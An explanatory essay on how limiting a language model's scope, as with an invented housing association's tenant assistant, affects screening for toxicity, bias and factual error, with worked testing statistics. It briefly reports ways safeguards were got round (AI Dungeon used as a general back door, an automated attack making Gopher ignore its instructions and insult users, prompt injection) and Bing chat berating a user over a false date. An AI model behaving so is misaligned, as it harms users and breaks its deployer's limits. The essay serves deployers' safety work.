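# Restricted deployment and open public release of language models: what limits on scope do for screening toxicity, bias and factual error

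## What restricted and open deployment are

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text it has so far. Organisations offer these models to the public in two broad ways. In a restricted deployment, the organisation offers the model only for stated purposes and limits the context in which it runs, what users may type, or what they may do with the output. In an open public release, it offers a general-purpose model to anyone for almost any purpose, through a chatbot, an API (a programming interface that lets other people's software send text to the model and get text back) or downloadable files. In both cases, the model will sometimes produce abusive, prejudiced or false text. Someone has to catch it, and how much they can catch depends a good deal on the kind of deployment.

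### One model, many jobs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term "general-purpose" to systems that can perform a variety of tasks, as opposed to one specialised function. The generality comes from the training. Developers feed the model an immense quantity of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to give each token a probability in the light of the tokens before it. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, the report on a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher from the laboratory DeepMind, write the probability of a whole text $X$ as a product of these predictions:

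$$P(X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid X_{<i})$$

Here $X_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $X_{<i}$ is everything before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, to improve its predictions. The formula covers every token of every document, whatever its subject, so the trained model can do many different tasks. For the same reason, as Rae and colleagues point out, the training objective only approximates any specific goal that someone has for the model.

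A prompt is the text that the model receives and continues. In most products it contains instructions that the deployer wrote, followed by whatever the user typed. The prompt can strongly affect what the model writes. When the Gopher team entered only the question "What am I thinking?", the model continued with a diary entry about lying awake on a Friday night, and on another attempt with something like a blog post about the Golden Globes. The team then added a page of text before the question that described a polite conversational partner and began a dialogue, and the same model answered questions about cell biology, mostly correctly. They also trained a second version of Gopher further on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue. Over 1,400 ratings, people showed no significant preference between the prompted version and the one with extra training.

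One model can serve thousands of jobs because customers can adapt it without training it. When OpenAI (2020) first sold access to its GPT-3 models, it described the product as a general "text in, text out" interface that customers could "program" by showing it a few examples of the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model as a typical case, and it separates the *model* (such as GPT-5) from the *system* around it (ChatGPT, with its chat window, web access and content processing). The business that builds the chatbot usually has no control over the model but a great deal over the system.

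An invented housing association, a landlord that lets homes at low rents, puts an assistant on its website to answer tenants' questions about rent and repairs. All figures given for the association below are also invented. It pays for a general-purpose model through an API and writes the model's instructions. Its software fetches passages from the tenancy handbook for the model to answer from, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant's open twin is a chatbot that runs on the same model weights and that anyone may ask about anything.

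The assistant's scope is the set of questions and uses that the association intends it to handle. Any other query is out of scope, whether it is harmless, like a request for a lasagne recipe, or harmful, like a request for help in frightening a neighbour. The prompt population is all the inputs that a deployment will receive. The assistant will receive many messages about broken boilers and late payments, while the twin will receive whatever people type.

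### Access, scope and weights

When people argue about "restricting" a model, they often conflate three separate decisions: who may use it, what they may use it for, and whether outsiders get the weights.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access. They run from fully closed, through gradual or staged release, hosted access (the developer runs the model and users type into it), API access and downloadable weights, to fully open, where the training data and code are public too. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, for instance, publishing four successively larger sizes over nine months in 2019. At most of these levels, the developer can also gate access by having its staff select who gets in. Restricting access is different from restricting purpose. A hundred vetted researchers with an unlimited chatbot have restricted access but no restriction on scope,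 while the tenants' assistant could be open to anyone on the internet and still handle only rent and repairs.

Making a model available does not mean that people can use it. Anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that the graphics chips needed to run it cost at least $200,000, even at reduced numerical precision. Meanwhile, anyone with a phone could use a closed model through a chat interface.

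A deployment is restricted only as far as something enforces the restriction. This is often a guardrail, a check outside the model that blocks or reroutes an input or an output. The video game AI Dungeon ran on a version of GPT-3 that its makers had trained further for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes the result as a general back door to GPT-3, since a product with one apparent purpose carried the model's full range of abilities. Anyone screening the game was in effect screening an open chatbot.

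A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and alter it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor use and slow down or cut off suspicious customers, but it loses most of this control once the weights are out. Solaiman notes that downloading a model makes it easier for users to weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters, and that restricting who can download it is unreliable because recipients can pass the files on. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version.

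Open-weight models can also be used in restricted deployments. The association could download one, run it on its own machines and offer tenants the same narrow assistant without giving them access to the weights. The original developer would lose its control over the model's use, some of which would pass to the association. Solaiman and colleagues list other advantages of hosting a model oneself, including privacy for sensitive data and a guarantee that the version stays the same after testing.

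### The faults, and when to look for them

Toxicity is rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning language, judged in its context. For example, an assistant's reply is toxic if a tenant reports mould in the bedroom and it says that people who live like pigs should expect it. Researchers often use a simpler definition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* uses "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language", which comes from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work that found umbrella terms like "toxicity" ambiguous, and they wrote narrower rules for Sparrow, their DeepMind dialogue agent, such as one against threatening statements.

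Bias is stereotyped output, or an unjustified difference in how groups of people fare. For example, two tenants might report the same leak in the same words, and a model might give Mr Clarke a repair date but advise Mrs Okafor to check that she is entitled to live there. Bias is hard to screen for because much of it shows up only when outputs are compared, and a reviewer who saw only one of these replies might pass it. A model can also be biased by handling some groups' writing less well than others'. Rae and colleagues measured how well Gopher and its smaller relatives predicted tweets from two collections, one aligned with African American English and one with White American English. Models of every size did worse on the African American collection, and the gap did not close as size increased.

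A factual error is a statement that is false, or that leaves out something needed to make it true. When a user asked Gopher who won the women's US Open in 2021, it named Naomi Osaka, but the winner was Emma Raducanu. A few questions later, the user asked whether it had any uncertainty about its answers so far, and it replied that it had none. The statement "Repairs are free" is also a factual error if the landlord charges for damage that tenants cause, because it leaves out that exception.

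Screening means finding and stopping faulty output. Before release, a team can send the system a sample of prompts and grade the answers. During use, guardrails can check each input and output, and staff can read logs and complaints. Every check sometimes flags acceptable text (a false alarm) and sometimes lets faulty text through (a miss). For example, a filter might raise a false alarm by blocking a tenant who reports "a bloody great hole in the ceiling".

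Testing before deployment is not enough by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often perform better in tests before deployment than in real conditions. Solaiman wants audits both before and after deployment, since some effects may not be detectable in advance. After deployment, however, it is difficult to trace a harm back to the system that caused it. Open weights make the developer's screening after deployment much weaker, because Solaiman and colleagues find that models running on other people's hardware are hard or impossible to monitor. Anyone who downloads a model can add their own checks, but they don't have to.

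### The early case for starting narrow

OpenAI made the case for gradual access in June 2020, when it opened its API as a private beta instead of publishing the GPT-3 weights. It gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for research, and most organisations could not afford to run models that large. Third, OpenAI said it was hard to predict the "downstream" uses of its models, meaning what customers and their users would do with them. It therefore seemed safer to start with an API and broaden access over time than to publish a model and be unable to adjust access if it turned out to have harmful applications.

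The reader may want to discount this a little, since revenue came first on the list, but the reasoning holds up whatever OpenAI's motives were. If nobody knows what the uses will be, and some will be bad, it makes sense to pick the option that can be reversed and learn from what happens. OpenAI also reviewed customers' applications before they went live and considered how open-ended each one was. It described harmful bias as arising from the interaction between a system and the context in which it is deployed, so the developers building on the model had to be part of the remedy.

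*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* illustrates how hard it can be to predict what a model will do. The researchers gave language models descriptions of defendants from a dataset of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this task, and the researchers believed that no one should use a language model for it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting that a person would reoffend was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

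The researchers attached heavy caveats to the data, and 63% accuracy is modest. For screening, it matters more that the model had the ability at all, along with its bias, and that a tester would have found neither without thinking to ask. A model behind a tenants' assistant may well have a similar ability. A housing officer might paste in an applicant's history and ask whether she is likely to fall behind with the rent. A crude topic filter would let the question through because it is about rent, even though it is well outside what the association meant the assistant to do.

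OpenAI's argument for restricting a model depends on the developer not knowing how people will use it. Once the developer has watched people use it for long enough, the same argument supports opening it up. DeepMind's Gopher paper, in December 2021, gave a reason for attending to particular uses that does not weaken with experience. Rae and colleagues assigned some harms to initial training, such as leaks of private information and poor performance in some languages, but thought many others might be better handled later, through further training for the particular job, monitoring, staged release, and guidelines and tests specific to the application.

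Their central reason was that safety depends on the application. They wrote that it is unclear what it would mean to align a language model (to make its behaviour fit human values) without knowing what the model is for. A dialogue agent should avoid toxic language, but a translation model may need to preserve it to be accurate. The housing association could easily run into both cases. Its assistant must never insult a tenant. If the association also uses the model to translate a tenant's statement about a neighbour who shouts racial abuse, however, omitting the slurs would damage the evidence.

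The same point applies to the paper's own measurements. Its tests for toxicity and bias were not tied to a particular application or group of users, so the desired behaviour was unclear. For example, Gopher often used words like "flee" and "escape" when it wrote about Syria, which a test for equal treatment of countries would count as a fault. But the team observed that forcing the model to write about every country in the same tone might erase historical and political context.

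They had other reasons for working downstream. Training a large model is expensive, so developers do it rarely, and a mistake made in training takes a long time to correct. A downstream fix can be quick, which matters when facts change, as the association's rents do every April. Another reason was that the same model may both write a product's answers and judge them. Its answers should contain no toxic text, but it needs exposure to toxic text to recognise it, so removing such text from the training data can make it worse at judging. Clumsy filtering can also harm the model's handling of language by or about marginalised groups.

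Rae and colleagues cautioned that whether a particular harm is best dealt with downstream is an empirical question. If the downstream fix fails in practice, the mistake remains until someone trains the next model. Their own results were mixed. Larger Gopher models were more toxic unless they were given a prompt to be respectful, polite and inclusive, in which case toxicity did not increase with size. Yet in parallel work that the paper describes, an automated attack got the prompted version to produce discriminatory jokes and insults directed at the user, occasionally preceded by a statement that it was ignoring its instructions.

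The argument also has a gap if it is used to support restriction. It shows that the standard for a good answer has to come from the application, but not that the application has to be narrow, since an open chatbot is an application too. But the chatbot's users ask it to translate abuse in one message and to console them in the next, so whoever screens it has to work out which task each message belongs to before deciding what counts as a fault. In a narrow deployment, most of that is settled in advance. Glaese and colleagues made roughly this choice when they confined Sparrow to information-seeking conversation, on the grounds that "better-defined contexts make it easier to define harms". Even so, they wrote 23 rules and warned that the set would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

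### What has changed by late 2026

OpenAI's plan to broaden access over time is more or less complete for chatbots. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), and traffic through Google's API has reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute.

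So a restricted deployment no longer prevents anyone from using a general-purpose model. If the assistant declines a tenant's question, the tenant can ask an open chatbot on the same phone seconds later. For the association, linking to the open twin would be cheaper than building an assistant, and the twin would attempt far more of the questions. The limits are therefore worthwhile only if they let the association test the questions tenants really ask, decide beforehand what a wrong answer is, and stop one before a tenant acts on it.

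## Deciding what to restrict

The housing association has to choose its limits before testing, because they determine which questions the tests must cover. It can restrict seven things: the subject, the form of the input, the length of the conversation, the form of the output, what people may do with the output, who may use the assistant, and whether a member of staff checks an answer before anyone relies on it. Each limit takes something away from users. Software can fully enforce some limits (a menu with six options accepts only six inputs), but others exist only as terms in a contract, and the deployer learns of a breach after it happens, if at all.

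### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

For about two years, OpenAI made many of these choices together with its customers by reviewing applications before launch. It considered how open-ended and how risky each application was, whether OpenAI currently supported the use, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. Open-endedness weighed heavily because OpenAI thought misuse was especially likely where people could easily turn any prompt into large amounts of text. The company listed constraints that would make an application safer, including a human in the loop, limits on topic and on input and output length, and restrictions on who could use it.

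By March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3. OpenAI, in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), reported that it reviewed every application and required measures such as rate limits (caps on how often a user can send requests), user verification and testing, or human review. It also ran a content filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. OpenAI set the filter to err on the side of caution, accepting more false alarms as a result.

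OpenAI's requirements depended on the kind of application. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, explained that the company judged applications case by case but published guidelines on its likely decisions. The book's sample application answered questions only from a file of answers that the developer supplied, and Tingiris concluded that the guidelines made it "almost-always approvable". OpenAI was stricter about summarisers. A developer who started the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline* quoted its rule that it "sometimes" approved them, provided that the input was no longer than a paragraph (150 tokens) and a filter excluded unsafe text. The answer to another forum question, *Is it allowed if I use the API* for open-ended conversation, was no, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or ask it medical and legal questions.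 OpenAI would therefore probably have approved the tenants' assistant but not the open-ended version.

In the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one developer gave an example of the trouble with open-ended chatbots. The developer's team had built a general-knowledge chatbot on GPT-3 with no content filter. It gave very good answers about where to go in Hawaii, but when the team asked whether it was racist to use a particular racist word, it answered no, even when they reworded the question several times. Testing the chatbot only on holiday questions would have missed this problem.

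The review could also end a product. Jason Rohrer's Project December let people write a personality for a GPT-3 chatbot and then talk to it. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead*, Joshua Barbeau used it to imitate his dead fiancée and found that the conversations eased his grief. When Rohrer asked OpenAI for a larger quota, the company set three conditions: users could no longer build their own chatbots, a filter had to cover sensitive topics, and Rohrer had to monitor conversations for toxic language. Rohrer argued against them, and OpenAI shut the service down in September 2021, though it acknowledged that people had found value in it. The conditions made sense for screening, because nobody can test in advance the characters that users will invent, but banning those characters would have removed what people came for.

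OpenAI ended the review in stages. In November 2021, it abolished the waiting list for new developers but kept reviewing applications before launch (OpenAI, 2021). In June 2022, OpenAI and two rival providers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, still listed approval before launch as one way to enforce a provider's rules. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), developers no longer had to wait for approval from 25 October 2022, and no longer had to register their applications from 9 November. OpenAI would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring, which it believed would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction", according to an announcement that a developer copied into the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

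Developers did face friction. Some in the thread *New Open AI App Review Process* recalled long delays, and the developer who began the chatbot thread complained that a rule change had made a half-built product unapprovable. The claim about misuse is also plausible, because a reviewer reads a description of an application, whereas monitoring shows what people do with it. A reviewer who read a description of AI Dungeon as a fantasy game would have had little reason to expect players to use it as a general chatbot. But this kind of monitoring is designed to detect breaches of policy. An assistant that gives a tenant the wrong rent breaks no rule about hate or fraud, so OpenAI would have no particular reason to notice the error.

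Within weeks of ending the review, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the sort of open-ended conversational product that its guidelines had kept customers from building. Most decisions about scope now fall to the deployer, though some contracts retain parts of the old rules. The data company Databricks resells access to OpenAI's models. Under its *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements*, customers must keep chat applications "grounded or topical", so that users cannot ask the model general questions and get unrestricted answers. Customers must also authenticate outside users or log their identities or IP addresses. Databricks leaves customers to build these controls, so the contract alone does not restrict what users can ask.

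### Subject

In 2022, Google let the public try its conversational model LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, an app that strictly limited the subject of conversation. Users got three demos instead of an open chat window. In "Imagine It" they named a place and explored it in words, and in "List It" they gave a goal and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks. The third, "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)", was a free conversation about dogs "and only dogs" (Google, 2022), partly to test whether LaMDA could stay on the subject when users tried to change it. Google also restricted the audience, and Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* (2022) reported that small groups of Android users in the United States would get access first.

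Google had tested LaMDA internally for a year and then hired people to attack it. They found that it sometimes failed to answer messages containing certain terms because it could not distinguish harmless uses from hostile ones. They also found that it sometimes stereotyped people by gender or cultural background. Google added filters and techniques for keeping conversations on topic, and wrote that these had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

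Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, but "off topic" doesn't really apply to an open chatbot. Once a deployer sets a subject, a tester can mark any answer that strays from it as wrong without deciding whether it is also offensive or false. The limit helps most with factual error, because the facts about rent and repairs in one housing association's homes would fit in a handbook, and someone can check them all. It helps less with bias and toxicity, because even a conversation about dogs can easily turn to what sort of people keep pit bulls.

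Restricting a model to one subject shuts out people with a reasonable question just outside it. Software has to enforce the limit, through instructions to the model or a guardrail that classifies each message, and models don't always follow such instructions.

Providers of open products, by contrast, allow everything except a few uses. In November 2021, OpenAI barred adult content from its API because its system could not reliably tell harmful cases from acceptable ones. The ban took the place of reliable screening, but it also blocked people with legitimate uses. OpenAI said it hoped to allow the acceptable cases again as its filters improved.

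Open products often prohibit particular uses rather than whole subjects. OpenAI's rules, in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit political campaigning and election interference. They also prohibit building tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Neither rule stops a person from asking ChatGPT how to register to vote or what a rash might be. Prompts to the open version will therefore still include questions about elections and health, and screeners need to check the answers for errors.

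### Input and output

The tightest limit on input is a menu. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, its current guide for developers, recommends a drop-down list of checked values over an open text box where security matters. Suppose the association offered only 40 questions. Staff could screen all 40 answers before launch by reading and correcting them, then store them for use. Tenants could not prompt the assistant to produce abuse, because they could not type anything. But a tenant with black spots on the bedroom wall may not know whether to choose "damp", "ventilation" or "structural damage", and one whose problem is not on the list would get no help.

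Free text lets tenants describe the problem, but also type instructions to the model. OpenAI suggests capping input length to make this attack, called prompt injection, harder. Uploaded documents pose the same risk even when the tenant is honest, because a forwarded letter may contain instructions from a third party. Software can enforce a length cap exactly, but developers can comply with the cap without serving its purpose. After reading replies to the question about summarisers, the developer on the forum concluded that splitting a 600-token text into four calls might satisfy the 150-token rule.

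Limits on output can remove more faults. OpenAI advises developers, where possible, to return material that someone has already checked, for instance by sending a customer to the best-matching support article instead of composing a reply. Because the model only selects an answer, it cannot insult a tenant or invent a repair deadline. It can still pick the wrong article, and may do so more often for tenants whose English it handles badly. Tenants also lose the tailored reply and have to find the relevant line themselves.

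A deployer can also confine the model to filling in a form. The assistant might turn a tenant's message into a repair ticket with a category and an urgency from one to three. This almost rules out toxic language. The model could still be biased, giving Mr Clarke a one and Mrs Okafor a three for the same kind of leak, and those scores would look more neutral than a rude sentence.

Capping output length has a weaker record. OpenAI at first worried most about long misleading political articles, so it set maximum lengths for generated text. It then ran a pilot with longer outputs and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, according to a footnote in its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. It also caught people using GPT-3 for things that had not featured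 prominently in its risk assessments, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

OpenAI still recommends output caps as a way to reduce misuse, and they may help against spam. For the association, a short cap could do harm, because an answer might include "Repairs are free" but leave out the exception for damage that tenants cause.

### Length of conversation

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and within days users were posting conversations in which it was hostile. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes one in which it told a user that he was not happily married. In another, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and that a film already in cinemas had not come out. When the user corrected it, it told him he had been "wrong, confused, and rude".

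Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* attributed problems with the model to sessions of 15 or more questions. In these sessions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it tended to take on the tone of the messages it received. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new session, with the earlier text cleared.

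Software can completely enforce a five-turn cap on conversations, and the cap suits faults that build up over a conversation. It also makes testing easier, because a team can test whole five-turn conversations but could never test every two-hour one. Microsoft said its internal testing would not typically have found the long, intricate sessions that caused the trouble. But a cap does not prevent a false statement in the first reply.

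Microsoft reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure doesn't help much in judging a five-turn cap, because it leaves out users who needed, say, eight or twelve turns. Users complained and asked for longer chats so they could search more effectively. Five days after announcing the cap, Microsoft raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day, with a plan to allow 100 per day.

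A tenant who reports a leak has to give the address, the room, a description of the leak and times when someone will be at home, and say whether water is near the electrics. A five-turn limit might end the conversation just before the appointment is booked. The housing association could ask for most of these details in a form and use the conversation for the rest.

### Who may use it

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, many of them created by other users. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It had already tried parental controls and stricter filters. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes the restriction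 as in force and also mentions a two-hour daily limit for teenagers.

Excluding a group of users changes who reads the model's output but not the output itself. That makes sense if the harm depends mainly on the reader, as it may when a lonely 14-year-old talks to a chatbot character every night. The limit's effectiveness depends on how reliably the provider can identify the people it means to exclude. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how Character.AI would verify ages.

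The ban had drawbacks for the teenagers, including risks to their safety. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that losing the chatbots might put some young users at risk of self-harm. The company phased the ban in, first restricting hours, and gave users lists of other teen forums and mental health resources. Researchers who had studied young users argued in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) that the ban had also silenced their "creative, playful and emotionally expressive" experiments. A safety measure can be right overall and still do both kinds of harm, which a deployer will miss by counting only the faulty messages it prevents.

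The association could limit the assistant to its tenants by requiring a tenancy number at log-in. This would let it trace repeated abuse and give answers for the right building. However, it would also shut out anyone who has lost their number, or a daughter reporting a broken heater for her father. Since the answers about rent and repairs are already public, it seems better to keep the assistant open and require a log-in only for personal account details.

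### Permitted use and human review

Limits on use govern what customers may do with a model's answers. OpenAI, for example, forbids them to automate high-stakes actions in housing without human review. A housing association may therefore let its assistant explain how eviction works, but not start an eviction without that review. The rule doesn't correct the model's errors, but it limits the harm they can do. A tenant can dispute a wrong arrears figure in a chat reply, but she could lose her home if the same figure went into an automatic court filing.

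OpenAI's rule is a contract term, and OpenAI has little way of knowing what a housing officer does with an answer after copying it into an email. The association can enforce part of the rule in software by not connecting the assistant to the system that issues notices. It cannot use software in the same way to stop an officer from pasting in an applicant's history and asking whether the applicant will pay, so there it has to rely on staff rules and on reading the logs.

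Human review before use can in principle catch all three faults, but it is the most expensive of the seven limits. If the assistant drafts 400 replies a day and each takes two minutes to review, staff will spend more than 13 hours a day on review. A tenant who writes at midnight will also wait until morning for a reply. Reviewers need something to check replies against, so OpenAI recommends giving them the source material as well as the output. Even then, a reviewer who reads replies one at a time will miss most bias. The association would do better to hold back only replies about arrears, eviction or danger to life, using software that will not send them until someone approves. A tenant who reports danger to life also needs an immediate automatic emergency message.

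### A scope statement for the tenants' assistant

The association chooses free text on a narrow subject, answers that draw only on its own documents, and staff review for a few kinds of reply. It then writes the choices down in a scope statement, which testers can mark answers against and from which it can draft the model's instructions. This invented version has four parts:

> The assistant answers questions about paying rent and reporting repairs in the association's homes, using only the tenancy handbook and the association's current rent and repairs pages. It may explain how and when to pay, what to do after a missed payment, who is responsible for a repair, how to report it, how long it should take, and how to reach staff. Tenants may swear and may quote abuse they have received. The assistant must not make judgements or predictions about any person, including whether someone will pay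 the rent. It must also not give information about other tenants, legal advice on a dispute, medical advice, or help with anything unconnected with rent or repairs. Its fallback reply is "I can only help with rent and repairs. Our housing team can help with other questions about your home, and I can pass your message to them now. If you smell gas or anyone is in danger, please call the emergency services first."

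The wording does not settle how to handle a tenant who writes, "Can I stop paying rent until you fix the boiler?" The question is about rent and a repair, but it also asks for legal advice on a dispute. One tester would expect an answer and another the fallback reply, so their error rates would differ even if they read identical transcripts. A question about whether bedroom mould is making a child's asthma worse raises the same problem with the line about medical advice. Vague limits also troubled OpenAI's customers. When the company stopped approving applications in advance, a developer on the forum worried about spending months on a product before finding out that it broke a rule.

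The association needs to rule on particular cases and attach the rulings to the statement, since adding more adjectives to it won't help much. For the boiler question, it might decide that the assistant should explain how to chase a late repair, state that it cannot advise on withholding rent, and pass the message to a housing officer that day. The association should then rule on each new borderline question from the logs, and after a few months the rulings may well be more useful than the statement.

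A clear scope statement can still fail if it sends people to a worse source of advice. The tenant who gets the fallback reply may put her boiler question to the openly released version of the same model, which doesn't have the handbook and may answer from another country's law. If she stops paying rent as a result, the association's logs will still record her original conversation as a correct refusal.

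Some rough arithmetic helps with deciding which questions to refuse. Let $e_a$ be the share of answers to a type of question that the assistant would get wrong, $e_o$ the share that the open chatbot gets wrong, and $q$ the share of refused tenants who go and ask it. If a wrong answer does equal harm in both places, refusing misleads fewer people only when

$$q \, e_o < e_a$$

Suppose half of refused tenants turn to the open chatbot, and it is wrong 10% of the time on questions about this landlord. The chatbot then misleads 5% of refused tenants. If the assistant could answer with 3% errors, the association should bring the question into scope and write a handbook page for it. If the assistant would be wrong 8% of the time, the assistant should refuse. The association can measure the assistant's error rate, $e_a$, and can test the open chatbot to estimate its error rate, $e_o$. The share of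 refused tenants who turn to the chatbot, $q$, is hard to learn because the association's logs stop when the tenant leaves. The association can lower $q$ by making the fallback reply lead quickly to a person. A housing officer who rings back the same afternoon will probably lower it more than any wording of the reply.

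## Testing on the questions users will ask

The association can learn its assistant's error rate only by asking it questions and grading the replies, and the result depends heavily on which questions the association picks. The assistant will probably look excellent on 300 polite questions about direct debits, but it will look much worse on 300 angry messages about eviction. Both figures may be accurate, but each applies only to the kind of question tested. To find out how the assistant will treat tenants, the association needs to test it on a sample from its prompt population, the messages tenants will actually send.

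### One model, five sets of prompts

*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) defines what a tester evaluates as a *use case*, a pair $(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{P}_X)$ consisting of a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a population of prompts $\mathcal{P}_X$ from which someone can draw representative samples. The tenants' assistant and its open twin run on the same model, but they are two use cases, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the other. The same is true of a model with and without the deployer's instructions. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), which describes free testing software, points out that deployers often use instructions in the prompt to keep a model to its task, so scores that leave those instructions out do not represent the system's performance.

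Bouchard tested five models on five prompt populations and collected about 25,000 replies for each of the 25 pairings. The first two populations each contained 1,000 unfinished phrases for the model to continue. Earlier researchers had labelled the phrases in one as likely to draw toxic continuations, while those in the other had low toxicity scores. The third contained 1,000 conversations to summarise. The fourth contained 96 prompts that stated an opinion about a group, mostly about gender, and asked whether the model agreed. The fifth contained 78 pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in the group they named, such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as". Automatic classifiers then checked each reply for toxicity and stereotypes. The table gives the share of replies they flagged for three of the populations.

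| Model | Toxic, provoking phrases | Toxic, harmless phrases | Toxic, summaries | Stereotyped, harmless phrases | Stereotyped, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.181 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.293 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.351 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.645 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.335 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.089 |

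GPT-4o produced toxic text about 18% of the time when given provoking phrases and 0.3% of the time when given harmless ones. Its rate on summaries rounds to zero, so there could have been up to a dozen toxic summaries in 25,000. Someone who used the 18% figure to predict how a summarising tool would behave would probably reject a model that was fine for the job.

Bouchard concludes that the results varied more between prompt populations than between models. For toxicity, this is true when rates are compared as ratios. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 129 times as likely to produce toxic text on provoking phrases as on harmless ones, whereas the worst model on the provoking phrases produced toxic text less than four times as often as the best. The conclusion is less clear in percentage points. GPT-4o's rate varied by 18 points across all five populations, but the five models' rates spanned 46 points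 on the provoking phrases alone. The choice of model therefore still matters a great deal if users provoke it.

The ranking of the models also changed with the type of phrase. Flash-Lite did far worse than Pro on provoking phrases, so a deployer relying on that test would pick Pro. But on harmless phrases, which are probably closer to what tenants type, the classifier flagged Pro more than three times as often as Flash-Lite.

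All five models had a higher rate of flagged stereotypes when summarising conversations than when continuing harmless phrases, and GPT-4o's rate was three times as high. The toxicity results alone therefore don't show that a narrow task makes a model safe. A team that checked only for toxicity would have passed the summariser without finding the stereotypes. The higher rates may be because a faithful summary repeats the speakers' assumptions, and the classifier scores text regardless of its source. Stereotype rates were highest for prompts that asked for agreement with an opinion, where the classifier flagged between 11% and 28% of replies.

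Bouchard also compared the replies to prompts that were identical except for gender, scoring their similarity on a scale where 1 means the same. Summaries did best, at about 0.9. The paired sentences scored between 0.51 and 0.57, even though they produced almost no toxic text. Part of that gap must come from the task, since there are many ways to finish "The man should work as", and two attempts at the same sentence would also differ.

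The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date. The prompts came from academic collections, and each test covered a single reply with no surrounding conversation. Bouchard inspected the classifiers' highest, lowest and borderline scores and saw no systematic failures, but did not measure how often they were wrong. These limitations have little effect on the comparison between sets of prompts, because the same models and classifiers gave very different results when the prompts changed.

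### How much a clean test proves

Once the association has a random sample from the right population, it can calculate how much a good result is worth. Suppose staff put $n$ questions to the assistant and find nothing wrong with any reply. The true fault rate $p$ could still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. Each reply is sound with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ are sound with probability $(1-p)^n$. The next step is to find the fault rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

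$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ tests with no faults, the association can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about $3/n$, because at any higher rate a clean run would have less than about a 5% chance. For 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1%. At 500 replies a day (an invented figure), that is at most one fault every two days on average. The association could accept that rate for clumsy sentences, but not for wrong advice about a gas leak.

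For the open twin, 3,000 tests without a fault on a random sample of its own traffic would give the same 0.1% limit on the fault rate. At a billion replies a day, that still allows up to a million faults a day. ChatGPT's traffic was higher still by mid-2025, at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

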